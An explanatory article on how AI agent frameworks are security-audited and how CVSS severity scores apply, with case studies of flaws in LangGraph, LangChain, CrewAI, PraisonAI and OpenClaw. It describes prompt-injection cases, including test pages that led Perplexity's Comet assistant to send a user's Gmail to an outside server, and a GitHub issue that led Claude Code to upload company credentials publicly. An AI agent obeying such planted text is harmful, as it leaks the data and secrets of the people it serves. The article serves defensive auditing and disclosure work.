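# Security audits of AI agent frameworks and how CVSS severity scores apply to them

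## What is an agent framework, and what does a severity score tell you about it?

An agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, memory and other systems, and runs the loop in which the model acts. The model itself only produces text, and the framework turns some of that text into actions, such as querying a database, editing a file, sending an email or running a command. Security researchers examine these frameworks for flaws, publish what they find, and usually include a severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public method for rating software flaws from 0 to 10.

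Agents have security problems that a plain chatbot does not. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) traces them to three properties: an agent acts with delegated authority, keeps state, and reads web pages, emails and documents that strangers may have written. A harmful output that would only be text on a screen in a chatbot can become a transaction, a code commit or a shell command when an agent produces it.

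### One request through a framework

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through messaging apps. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes its parts in enough detail to follow a request from beginning to end. For example, a shop owner might message OpenClaw from a phone to ask which customers have overdue invoices.

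An adapter for the messaging app receives the message, checks the sender against a list of permitted people, and passes it to the gateway, a central server that handles every connection. The agent runtime then builds a prompt by putting the standing instructions, any installed "skills" (files that teach the agent a task) and the earlier conversation before the new message. It sends this prompt to the model provider.

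The model cannot look anything up itself, so it returns a tool call, a piece of structured text that contains the name of a tool and its arguments. Here the call might be a search through the invoice folder. The runtime intercepts this text, handles simple file reads and web fetches itself, and forwards commands for the user's machine to a separate local process. That process checks the command against a list of allowed commands, checks whether the user has approved it, and runs it either inside an isolated container or directly on the machine with full access to the files.

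The tool result goes back into the model's context, next to the owner's question. A customer or supplier may have written the text in that result. If an invoice contains a sentence aimed at the model and the model follows it as an instruction, that is a prompt injection. Otherwise the model makes further tool calls or writes its answer, which goes back to the phone. The framework saves the conversation and reloads it at the next turn, so a planted sentence can still have an effect later.

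Many frameworks connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), defines the host as the application that the user runs. The host keeps the full conversation, handles consent and opens a separate client for each server. A server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. The host has to enforce these limits, so the separation depends on the quality of the host's code.

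An auditor who takes such a system apart will usually look at six things:

- The orchestration code, which assembles prompts, reads the model's output, dispatches tool calls and asks for approvals.
- The tools. The main question is whether a tool checks the file path, command or query that the model wrote before acting on it.
- The MCP servers, which may run locally or remotely, and which often come from someone other than the framework's developer.
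- Saved state: conversation history, long-term memory and instruction files.
- Credentials, such as keys for the model provider and passwords for databases. The framework holds these so that the agent can act for its user.
- The web interface and other network connections, through which users, messaging apps and administrators reach the agent.

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 advisories (published notices of flaws) that researchers filed against OpenClaw, an agent framework, between January 31 and April 15, 2026. The gateway accounted for 121 and the messaging adapters for 119, together just over half. Only 11 concerned the model's context window, meaning everything the model reads during a session. These counts cover only one framework and partly reflect where people chose to look. Suwansathit and colleagues also warn against dismissing the 11, since an attacker who controls what the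 model reads can work above all the runtime's policy checks.

### Flaws in code and behaviour of models

If an agent deletes a folder that its user wanted to keep, the cause may be undesired behaviour by the model or a flaw in the framework's code. The model may have misread the request or followed an instruction planted in a web page. Alternatively, it may have correctly asked to delete one temporary file, but the tool mishandled the path and removed the folder containing it. A maintainer can repair the faulty code in the tool. No comparable patch exists for a model's tendency to follow planted instructions, but developers can train against it or limit what the framework lets the model do.

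*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harmless model output can still set off an insecure operation if the surrounding code handles it badly, and that a harmful output may do nothing because a guardrail stops it first. Testing the model alone is therefore a poor way to judge the agent's security.

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied 295 advisories that mention language-model software. They found mostly familiar coding weaknesses, especially code or command injection, and no new class of weakness. But they also found that the label for the coding error often leaves out how an attacker would reach it. For example, the advisory for a flaw in the package spacy-llm correctly recorded a code injection, but the advisory format has no field to show that the attack path ran through prompt templates and model-generated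 content.

In principle, the bodies that catalogue security flaws treat AI products like any others. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The rules forbid deciding a case solely on the basis that the product is AI. There is still dispute over whether a successful prompt injection by itself meets that definition.

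### Kinds of security assessment

People use the word "audit" loosely for several activities, which produce different kinds of evidence.

| Assessment | How it works | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Source-code audit | Reviewers read the code and configuration and trace how outside input reaches sensitive operations | Flaws, with their causes and their places in the code |
| Penetration test | Testers attack a running installation, within limits agreed with its owner | Weaknesses of that installation, including configuration mistakes |
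| Red-team exercise | A team pursues an attacker's goal, such as reaching customer records, by whatever route the rules allow | An account of how far the team got and whether the defenders noticed |
| Bug bounty | An organisation pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report | Separate reports over a long period, with uneven coverage |
| Automated scan | A program searches code, dependencies or live servers for known patterns | Many candidates, some of them false alarms |

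"Red-teaming" has a narrower meaning in AI, where it usually refers to sending a model adversarial prompts to see whether it produces something unsafe. The result doesn't show whether the framework around the model is secure. A model can pass the test even if its framework lets anyone on the internet give it orders.

Real projects combine these methods. AgentLens, Lv and colleagues' tool, analyses an agent's source code for suspicious paths and then tries to trigger each one in a running copy. It confirmed 44 vulnerabilities in five popular coding agents. Only twelve of the reported issues had public identifiers when the paper appeared, so the number of identifiers can be much lower than the number of vulnerabilities an audit found.

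### From report to patch

A flaw in PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running several agents together, is a typical example. PraisonAI included an old web server with authentication switched off by default, so anyone who could reach the server could list the configured agents and start their workflow without a password. The advisory, which the open vulnerability database OSV reproduces as *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026), gives the cause, the affected versions (2.5.6 to 4.6.33) and the fixed version (4.6.34).

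The person who finds a flaw first reports it to the project's maintainers. On GitHub, which hosts much open-source software, a project can let researchers do this privately, as GitHub's *Configuring private vulnerability reporting for a repository* explains. The maintainers check the report, write a fix and draft the advisory. GitHub asks them for a title, the affected products, and a description that covers the impact and any patch or workaround.

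A CVE is a public identifier for a single vulnerability, and only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may assign one. Many CNAs are vendors that cover their own products, and the CNA with the most fitting scope gets the first opportunity to assign the identifier. GitHub is a CNA for projects on its platform that no other CNA covers. Its security staff check each request against the CVE Program's rules and typically handle it within 72 hours, according to GitHub's *Removing the stigma of a CVE*. The non-profit MITRE is a CNA of last resort for products that no other CNA covers. A maintainer cannot have a valid CVE withdrawn just because they dislike its severity score.

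GitHub assigned CVE-2026-44338 to the PraisonAI flaw and published the record on May 8, 2026 (OSV, *CVE-2026-44338*, 2026). A CVE record must give the type or cause of the flaw, normally with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software weaknesses. This record lists three, including CWE-306 (missing authentication for a critical function) and CWE-1188 (an insecure default). It also includes a CVSS score of 7.3 and a vector, the string of judgements used to calculate the score. The vector describes an easy attack over the network that needs no account or user action and does limited harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

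The record then passes to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs. For years the NVD tried to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every CVE. NIST stopped trying in April 2026, after submissions had risen 263% in five years (NIST, 2026). It now gives priority to software that the federal government uses, software that a US executive order defines as critical, and flaws in the KEV catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities (The Hacker News, 2026). NIST has also stopped routinely adding a second score where the CNA has supplied one. For a small agent framework outside those groups, the CNA's score may well be the only one.

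The last step, installing the patch, is up to whoever runs the software. Attackers read advisories too. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-44338*, recorded a scanner looking for this flaw three hours and 44 minutes after the advisory entered GitHub's central database on May 11, but the CVE record had already been public for three days. The scanner only listed the agents and didn't start a workflow. Still, three days is not long for a volunteer or a small company to notice a new version and install it.

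Version 4.6.34 did not fully fix the problem. PraisonAI also generates server code for its users, and the generated servers still had authentication off by default. This became a second CVE, described in Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47393* and fixed in version 4.6.40. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026) gives it a score of 9.8. The two CVEs have the same ratings for ease of attack and differ only in the three ratings for harm, which are all low for the first and all high for the second.

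### Severity and risk

CVSS grew out of a research project that a US government advisory council commissioned in 2003, as Gomstyn and Jonker recount in *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* Vendors then rated flaws by their own, incompatible methods. FIRST, a non-profit association of incident responders, now maintains the system. People usually quote the base score, which is calculated in a fixed way from the flaw's own characteristics. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical. Versions 3.x and 4.0, both in use, share these bands. The much older version 2 had no Critical band, so a version 2 "High" can be anything from 7.0 to 10.0.

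A base score rates one flaw, not the whole framework, and a project may have many published scores simply because many people have examined it. The score also doesn't measure the danger to a particular user. The NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* page states, "CVSS is not a measure of risk." Severity is how bad a flaw is technically, while risk also depends on who is exposed, how likely an attack is and what would be lost.

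Suppose two companies install the same framework, and its file-reading tool has a flaw that lets anyone who can connect to the agent read any file on the machine. Both companies see the same score in the advisory, 7.5 (High), but they need to respond differently. One runs the agent on an isolated test machine with made-up data, so it can wait for its next routine update. The other runs the agent on its public website, on a server that also stores customer records, and should take it offline the same day.

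This gap between severity and risk can be very wide for agents because the operator decides what an agent may do. An intruder who starts a PraisonAI workflow might only run up a bill with the model provider. But if the workflow has tools for running commands or sending messages, the same request could write files or send out internal data. Clark concludes that the worst outcome is whatever the workflow has permission to do, and no one scoring the flaw from outside can know what that is.

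The base score also leaves out how likely a vulnerability is to be exploited. In *Prioritizing patching*, Wixey cites research showing that only 2% to 5% of published vulnerabilities are ever seen to be exploited, and finds that a high score is a poor guide to which ones. The figure dates from 2024 or earlier, before the fast AI-assisted exploitation that Clark describes, so the share may have risen since. CVSS has optional metrics for evidence of attacks and for local conditions, but public databases seldom fill them in, and only the organisation running the agent can assess local conditions.

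## How do researchers audit an agent framework?

An audit of an agent framework starts much like an audit of an ordinary web application. The auditors decide what to examine, find where outsiders' data comes in, and check what the program does with it. They also have to treat the language model's output as untrusted input, because anyone whose text the model reads may have influenced it. Because the model can respond differently on each run, the same attack can fail once and work the next time, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a framework is safe.

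### Scope and the attacker's position

Auditors first decide which version and components to examine, and what to assume the attacker can already do. The attacker might be an anonymous visitor, a logged-in user, the author of a web page that the agent will read, the operator of an MCP server, or someone who has already broken into the database. Whether a behaviour is a flaw can depend on who triggers it. Running commands is normal when the machine's owner requests it, but can be a serious flaw when a stranger triggers it by sending the agent a document.

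For AgentLens, Lv and colleagues assume an auditor who works for the developer and has the source code, prompts, permission settings and a test copy with its normal defences switched on. The attacker can use only the routes the agent already offers outsiders, such as chat messages, uploaded files and tool results.

Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point says in Nexus Podcast's *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks* that attackers used to need an open port or some unusual interface, whereas an agent accepts messages from strangers by design. His team audited frameworks rather than finished agents because a flaw in a framework can affect every agent built on it, whatever tools developers add.

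### Mapping trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a place where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) diagrammed the data flows in OpenClaw and found three main boundaries: where user input enters the agent's core, where the core hands work to tools and skills, and where the agent contacts outside resources over the network. At each boundary they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component sits between the two. Auditors can use the answer to the last question to identify which code to read.

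They combined this map with STRIDE, a standard list of six types of threat. They set aside denial of service, which usually shows up only in a running system, and repudiation, which concerns the integrity of logs. They used the other four to identify five areas of the code: prompt handling, tool and skill execution, isolation, network communication, and authorization.

Audit firms work in a similar way. Before the AI company Perplexity launched its Comet browser, it hired Trail of Bits to test the built-in assistant. The firm described its method in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). The testers divided the product into two zones, the user's machine and Perplexity's servers, and noted which of the assistant's tools moved data between them. They saw a possible attack because the assistant could read a stranger's web page and also had access to sites where the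 user was logged in. They then built pages that made the assistant send the user's Gmail messages to an outside server when the user asked only for a summary of the page.

### Following untrusted data

Researchers then trace untrusted data from its sources to "sinks", the operations where it can do harm, such as shell commands, database queries, file writes and web requests. This is called taint analysis. In a web application, most untrusted data arrives in requests from browsers. In an agent framework, it also comes from retrieved documents, tool results, saved memories, installed skills and the arguments the model writes for its tool calls.

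Lv and colleagues found such a path in Aider, an open-source coding agent. A file in a code repository gave an internal network address as the source of some documentation, and the task asked Aider to fetch that documentation. Aider asked the user to confirm and then requested the address. The confirmation established only that the user wanted to fetch something, and nothing in the code checked whether the address pointed inside a private network. This flaw is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets someone else's machine to send requests to places the attacker can't reach directly.

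Because frameworks reload saved text into later prompts, the auditor also has to follow it into storage and out again.

### Checking that every route enforces the same rule

Many frameworks let people design an agent in a visual editor or a configuration file. The editor may refuse certain connections or reject an unsafe web address. If the engine that runs the workflow doesn't repeat these checks, anyone can bypass them by calling the API directly or importing a handwritten file.

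In *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks*, Lusk looks for this problem by taking each security check in the code, listing every other entry point that handles the same data, and looking for the same check there. Web developers have known about the weakness for some twenty years, as the mistake of relying on checks in the user's browser. Agents add a new route to it, because a planted document can lead a model to produce input that the editor would have blocked. Lusk found more flaws this way than by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs. The method can't detect a check that is missing everywhere, because there is nothing to compare.

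Auditors can also read a project's security fixes and search neighbouring code for the same mistakes. Two of Lusk's findings in OpenClaw came from reading the project's security fixes.

### Testing a running copy

Auditors then install the framework, first with its default settings, and check which network ports it opens, whether it requires a password, and whether commands run in isolation. The PraisonAI flaw was one such default. LangGraph, a framework for multi-step agents, also lacks built-in authentication when self-hosted, according to Check Point, so the operator has to add a login.

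Some operations become reachable only after the agent has done other work, so AgentLens leads the agent through a realistic task of up to five turns and places the test input at the relevant point. Lv and colleagues decided in advance what would count as a violation for each type of flaw, then checked the agent's actions for it. Security experts reviewed the results by hand.

Lusk reproduces every finding at least three times before reporting it. Three trials are enough for a missing password check, which behaves the same way each time, but too few for an attack that depends on the model's response. If such an attack works one time in five, three independent trials will all fail about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), and testers need 14 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

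Small changes to a test page can also change the result. One of Trail of Bits' test pages for Comet contained accidental spelling mistakes, and the attack worked. When the testers corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the page's warning as fraudulent and ignored it. If the testers had spelled everything correctly the first time, they might have concluded that the assistant resisted this kind of attack.

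A useful report gives the attack's success rate, along with the model and configuration tested. Lusk planted a document in the search index of an agent built with the LlamaIndex framework to see whether it would change the agent's choice of tool. The document changed the choice in 50% to 83% of cases when the agent received the raw text, but had no measurable effect when the framework summarised the text first. Even an attack with a low success rate is a concern if the attacker can repeat it freely.

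### Check Point's audit of LangGraph

Auditors also have to check whether several flaws can be combined into a more serious attack. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) split each attack path into preconditions, execution and impact. An auditor can then ask what an attacker needs before exploiting a given flaw, and whether another flaw supplies it. This was the central question in Yarden Porat's audit of LangGraph at Check Point.

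Porat's team wanted to know how agent frameworks store what an agent has done so far. LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, had around 50 million downloads a month in mid-2026. Its checkpointer component saves the agent's state at each step so that the agent can resume later or a developer can inspect its history. A flaw there could affect the entire workflow. The checkpointer also takes in data that may have come from outside and later turns it back into live objects in the program, which is risky for any software.

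*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes a combination of two flaws. One was an SQL injection (CVE-2025-67644), a flaw that lets outside input change the meaning of a database query. An application can ask LangGraph for past checkpoints and filter them, for example by user. Each filter has a field name and a value. LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer handled the values safely but pasted the field names straight into the query, so a person who controlled a field name could rewrite the query.

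The other flaw (CVE-2026-28277) was in the code that loads a saved state. LangGraph stores states in a compact binary format called msgpack. To rebuild certain Python objects, the loader read the name of a function from the stored data and called it. An attacker who could write that data could therefore choose which function ran. Security researchers call this unsafe deserialization.

The loader flaw is useful only to someone who can already write to the database, but the injection removed that requirement. An attacker could alter the query so that its results included a forged checkpoint. LangGraph then loaded the checkpoint as if it were a saved state, which ran the attacker's code on the server. An auditor who had examined only one of the flaws might have reported just a data leak in the query or a loader problem that required write access to the database.

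An attacker who can run code on such a server can get at whatever the agent can reach. Check Point lists the keys for model providers, all past conversations, customer records from connected systems, and a route into the internal network.

#### Which deployments were exposed

The attack worked only if a team hosted LangGraph itself with the SQLite checkpointer, and its application gave users access to the history function and control of the filter. LangChain's own hosting service uses PostgreSQL instead and was not vulnerable. The download figure therefore gives little indication of how many servers were open to attack. The case also qualifies Tal's reason for auditing frameworks, because the flaw's importance depended on how each developer had used LangGraph.

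Porat found a similar injection in the checkpointer for the Redis database (CVE-2026-27022), under the same conditions. Check Point's summary for general readers lists Redis deployments as vulnerable to the whole chain, but the evidence for code execution covers only SQLite. Porat's technical account describes the Redis flaw as a separate, parallel issue, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27022 Detail* (2026) mentions only the bypassing of access controls.

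#### How the fixes came about

Check Point reported all three flaws to LangChain on November 19, 2025, and helped design and check the fixes. LangChain fixed the SQLite injection first, on December 10, which broke the chain. The Redis fix followed on February 20, 2026, and the change to the loader on March 5. Check Point published its account in June. LangChain also tightened several places where the code inserted numbers directly into queries. Porat considered these worth fixing as an extra layer of defence. LangChain describes one of them in its advisory and did not count it as a vulnerability.

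LangGraph's maintainers and Porat described the danger differently. In their advisory on the injection, *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (GitHub, 2025), the maintainers argue that people who are allowed to choose filter fields probably have legitimate access to the database anyway, but they concede that the flaw defeats filters that an application relies on to keep users' data apart. In their advisory on the loader, *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (GitHub, 2026), they call the flaw a "post-exploitation" issue and say they know of no practical way to exploit it in existing deployments. That is reasonable for installations with the December patch, but Porat's chain was a practical way to exploit those without it. The advisories rate the injection High and the loader flaw Moderate, and neither rating describes the two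 flaws combined.

The loader fix adds a list of object types that are safe to rebuild, but LangGraph blocks other types only if the operator turns on a strict mode. By default, it logs a warning and loads them anyway, so upgrading without turning on strict mode leaves much of the weakness in place.

Other researchers independently found both the SQLite injection and the loader flaw. Three weeks before Check Point's report, GitHub's *LangGraph SQLite Checkpoint Filter Key SQL Injection POC for SqliteStore* (2025) described the same kind of mistake with filter fields in LangGraph's SQLite store. A search for similar code after that mistake was fixed could have found the injection in the checkpointer.

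Disclosure doesn't always end with a public notice. Lusk reported a different issue to LangGraph, whose maintainers closed it as "by design", and Lusk eventually accepted their reasoning. Tal says in the podcast that the internet company Cloudflare fixed two critical flaws that Check Point had found in its system for running customers' code. Cloudflare paid for the reports but issued neither a CVE nor an advisory. It also distributes that software for others to run themselves, and anyone still on an older version had no official notice to update.

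### What each method misses

Source code scanners miss many flaws in agent frameworks because their rules come mostly from conventional web applications. Zhang and colleagues tested two widely used scanners on 217 published OpenClaw flaws. Semgrep detected 21.7% of them and CodeQL 13.8%. Rules written for agents, based only on earlier advisories, raised detection to 66.8% for Semgrep and 75.1% for CodeQL. The test was generous because a scanner got credit for any warning in a file that the eventual fix changed.

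With the extra rules, each scanner raised about 3,500 or more warnings on a current version of OpenClaw. The researchers checked 50 of them by hand, and six were correct. Some flaws also leave no pattern for a rule to match. For example, a list of forbidden commands that lacks an entry looks just like a complete one in the code, so the auditor has to know what the list was meant to contain.

A scanner's accuracy also depends heavily on the code it is tested on. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) report in *Agent Audit* that their scanner found 40 of 42 flaws in a set of 22 code samples, with six false alarms. When Lv and colleagues ran the same tool on Langflow, a visual builder for agents, none of its findings were real flaws. It had flagged dummy keys in test files as hardcoded credentials, for example. The tool found three real flaws in Aider.

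Fuzzing can miss flaws because it tests only the code its inputs reach, but the flaws it finds are real because the program misbehaved during the test. AgentFuzz, a fuzzer for agents, tests for flaws that a single prompt can trigger. It found three in Langflow and none in Aider, where none of its 30 starting prompts reached a dangerous operation.

Penetration tests and red-team exercises are good at showing real consequences, but they cover only the routes the testers had time to try. A red team that reaches customer records through a stolen password may never test the tool code. Manual code review can catch missing checks and broken assumptions that scanners don't detect, but it is slow, and reviewers who divide a framework by component can overlook an attack chain that spans several of them.

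### AI-assisted auditing

Language models now do some of this reading and testing. AgentLens uses a Claude model from the AI company Anthropic. It builds a map of the agent's components and the calls and data flows between them, and marks suspected weaknesses and existing safeguards on the map. It then searches for paths from an outside input to a dangerous operation, writes a test for each path and runs it. Across five coding agents, it found 70 such paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, a rate of 63%. Each agent took about 40 minutes.

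Lv and colleagues also tried the system on 20 known OpenClaw flaws. It found 15 and raised no false alarms. The same model without the map and the tests found none in one run and two in each of two others, so most of the gain came from the procedure around the model. The full system's results were fairly stable, with seven or eight flaws found in each of five runs on Aider using the same map. No one knows how many flaws remain in the five agents, and the model's training data may have included descriptions of some of the OpenClaw flaws.

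The numbers are much larger for open-source software in general, where Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found. By November 2, 2026, the models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those valid. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had patched 629 as far as Anthropic knew.

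The 94.2% figure includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The reviewed candidates also weren't a random sample, because Anthropic sends the most severe ones for review first. 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the project's public ledger about five months after its launch in April. The ledger listed 247 findings as withdrawn or duplicate and only 202 as fixed. Garrity also cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of the five findings Anthropic's model reported in curl, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Five findings are too few to disprove the general rate, but they show how far a maintainer's verdict can differ from it.

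The models also tend to overrate severity. In an earlier update, Anthropic reported that reviewers had checked 1,752 findings its model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% valid but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical.

AI has made some of the work much faster. Trail of Bits reports that an OpenAI model built a fuzzing campaign for zlib, a common compression library, in a single day, work that once took skilled researchers weeks. Checking and fixing flaws have not sped up as much. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report, and Tal expects most important projects to take one to three years to adopt AI for finding and fixing flaws. The maintainers of nearly all the frameworks that Tal's team audited had not yet done so.

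## What have published audits found?

Most of the serious flaws that researchers have reported in agent frameworks are types programmers have known about for decades. Frameworks load saved data without checking it, build database queries out of untrusted text, or run a web server without a password. Agents mainly add new ways to reach these flaws.

### Check Point's Black Hat study

On August 5, 2026, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of Check Point presented flaws in six frameworks at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Two were LangChain, a widely used library for building applications on language models, and its sister project LangGraph. The others were Microsoft Agent Framework, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), and CrewAI and AutoGen, which are both made for teams of agents.

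According to *The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026), an article about the talk, the two researchers discussed 11 vulnerabilities. In the Nexus Podcast, Tal gives totals of 21 reported findings and 12 CVEs for a list of products that also includes Cloudflare's. The flaws in Google's and Microsoft's frameworks had no CVE at the time of the talk, so the 12 CVEs are not just the 11 vulnerabilities plus one.

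Tal says most of the flaws were simple to fix because the cause was usually a missing check or a wrong calculation. Callahan (2026), in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework*, puts the total bounties at $17,133.70, which is the sum of $10,000 from Microsoft, $4,000 from LangChain and $3,133.70 from Google.

Porat and Tal argue that the framework, more than the prompt, is now the weak point. They think developers should assume that some prompt injections will succeed and plan for what the framework then does with the attacker's text. According to Rousseau (2026) in *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, the title of their talk, "No tools required", means that injected text can take over an agent that has no tools, because the text still passes through the framework's own memory and storage code.

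One of the CrewAI findings supports this. CrewAI used an old library to extract text from PDF files, and Tal says the vulnerable parser dated from 2005. He doubts CrewAI's developers realised how much else the library did when extracting text, such as decompressing data and processing fonts and images. An attacker only had to get the agent to open a document. Even a model that ignored every instruction in the document would not have prevented the attack, because the parser runs before the model sees any text.

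But Porat and Tal audited only frameworks, so their study can't show that frameworks are weaker than models. Attackers can still manipulate models. *The Runtime Is the Bug* cites a January 2026 review of 78 studies by Maloyan and Namiot, who report success rates above 85% for attackers who adapt to the defences. Tal considers the defences inside current models quite reliable, though not perfect. Rousseau mentions a case at the games company Roblox, where a hidden instruction in a GitHub issue led the coding agent Claude Code to upload company credentials to a public repository. This kind of attack can succeed without a coding error in the framework if the agent has credentials and is free to publish.

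### Unsafe deserialization

Frameworks constantly save an agent's work (serialization) and load it again, so the weakness in LangGraph's loader can also appear in many other places.

#### The LangChain flaw

The best-known example is CVE-2025-68664 in LangChain's core package, which Porat of Cyata found in late 2025. LangChain marks its own serialized objects with a reserved key. The function that saves data should have labelled outside data containing that key as ordinary, but it didn't. An attacker could therefore include the key in their data, and LangChain would treat that data as one of its own objects when loading it.

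The attacker's data most often arrives in the metadata fields of a model's response, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), which reproduces the advisory. A prompt injection can influence these fields, which accompany the visible answer, and some of LangChain's streaming and message-history functions save them and load them again.

The main danger was that attackers could steal secrets such as API keys, which developers often keep in environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts). By default, LangChain's loader could replace a "secret" object with the value of an environment variable. Cyata (2025) describes a way to steal secrets even if the attacker never sees the agent's replies. The loader accepted a class that makes a web request as soon as the program creates an instance of it, and the attacker could choose the destination and put a secret in the request.

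According to Cyata, the flaw had been in the code for two and a half years. Porat first studied the loading function, where such attacks take effect, but the mistake was in the saving function. It was also an omission, which is harder to notice than an incorrect line of code.

GitHub, acting as the CNA, gave the flaw a score of 9.3 (Critical) under CVSS 3.1. The vector, recorded in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), describes an easy network attack that needs no account or user action. The rated harm is high for confidentiality, low for integrity and none for availability, which fits a flaw that mainly leaks secrets.

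Tal describes the flaw more broadly in the podcast than the advisory does. He says that any agent relying on LangChain could have been attacked, and he refers to remote code execution. The advisory lists twelve ways of using LangChain that expose an application, some of them very common, and limits the attacker to classes from packages that LangChain trusts. According to Cyata's original report, Porat had found no way to run code through the loading function alone. The application would also have to use the loaded object to fill in a template.

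LangChain's maintainers acknowledged the report within a day and published the fix on December 23, 2025, less than three weeks after Porat sent it. They paid him $4,000; the project's largest previous bounty was $125. They also changed several defaults, although this broke some existing applications. The loader now accepts a much shorter list of classes, no longer reads secrets from the environment unless a developer enables this, and blocks the risky template format.

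#### Similar flaws elsewhere

The JavaScript version of LangChain had the same mistake, which was assigned CVE-2025-68665. A later LangChain advisory in GitLab's database describes another deserialization problem and a way for an attacker's data to avoid the new labelling, so the December fix was incomplete.

LangGraph has had at least two flaws of this type. One is the loader flaw that Porat combined with an SQL injection, which OSV's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) lists at 6.8 (Medium) under CVSS 3.1. The other is in LangGraph's cache, which stores results for reuse and is off unless a developer enables it. When the usual storage format failed, the cache fell back on pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. OSV's *CVE-2026-27794* (2026) gives this flaw 6.6 (Medium), also under CVSS 3.1. The scores are lower because both vectors assume an attacker who already has high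 privileges.

The flaw in Microsoft Agent Framework has no CVSS score, although Callahan calls it the most severe of the eleven. One user's injected text could place a harmful object in the agent's saved state. When another user returned to an earlier point in the session, the framework loaded the object and ran the attacker's code on the server. Microsoft paid a $10,000 bounty and, according to Tal, completely reworked the framework's serialization. Microsoft issued no CVE because the framework was still a pre-release version. Few companies were probably running it in production, but those that were had no public notice of the flaw.

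### Injection, file paths and web addresses

*CVE-2026-28277*, by the patch-management company Action1, lists a score of 7.3 (High) for the SQL injection in LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer and 6.5 (Medium) for the similar flaw in the Redis checkpointer. An attacker could reach the SQLite flaw through an ordinary request to the application, without involving the model.

Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's older toolkit for building agents, had a flaw that allowed remote code execution through a search filter (CVE-2026-26030). The flaw was in the Python version, in a component that keeps documents in memory so an agent can search them by meaning. *The Runtime Is the Bug* reports that Microsoft rated it Critical and fixed it in version 1.39.4.

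In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, an agent could call a file-transfer function that wrote to whatever local path the call contained (CVE-2026-25592). An attacker who influenced the model could therefore choose where the file went. The consequences depend on the machine, because a file in the right place may later run as a program. Microsoft fixed this in version 1.71.0 and suggested that developers restrict the function to a list of permitted paths.

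#### Cyera's findings in LangChain and LangGraph

In March 2026 the data-security company Cyera disclosed three flaws in LangChain and LangGraph. Its researcher Vladimir Tokarev says in The Hacker News (2026) that each exposes a different kind of data: files, secrets in the environment, and conversation history.

The first is CVE-2026-34070, which Cyera's *LangDrained* lists at 7.5 (High). LangChain loads prompt templates from file paths given in a configuration, but it didn't check whether a path led outside the intended folder, a flaw known as path traversal. Tenable's *CVE-2026-34070* explains that the application has to accept prompt configurations that a user can influence, and that the attacker can read only files with certain extensions, such as .txt, .json and .yaml. These conditions are much narrower than The Hacker News suggests when it writes that the three flaws could drain data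 from "any enterprise LangChain deployment". LangChain fixed the flaw in version 1.2.22.

The other two kinds of data correspond to the LangChain serialization flaw and the SQL injection in LangGraph, both of which Porat had also reported. LangChain's advisory on the serialization flaw credits Porat with reporting the bug and Tokarev with findings that led to the safer defaults. Adding up the totals from different companies' reports would therefore count some flaws twice.

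#### CrewAI's file and web tools

Porat reported four flaws in CrewAI, two of them in tools that did not check their input well enough. A tool for loading JSON files would read any file on the server (CVE-2026-2285). Search tools would fetch any web address, including internal ones, a flaw known as server-side request forgery (CVE-2026-2286). The CERT Coordination Center handled the disclosure, and its notice, *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), gives no CVSS scores.

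Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29050 · Crewai · Crewai* (2026) lists the second flaw at 9.8 (Critical) under CVSS 3.1. That score assumes high harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the entry describes only the reading of content that should be private. If reading were the only harm, the same formula would give 7.5 (High).

### Code execution without an effective sandbox

Some agents are meant to run code that the model writes, so the framework needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage harmful code can do. CrewAI's Code Interpreter tool used a Docker container for this. When Docker was unavailable, the tool ran the code in a weaker sandbox inside Python instead.

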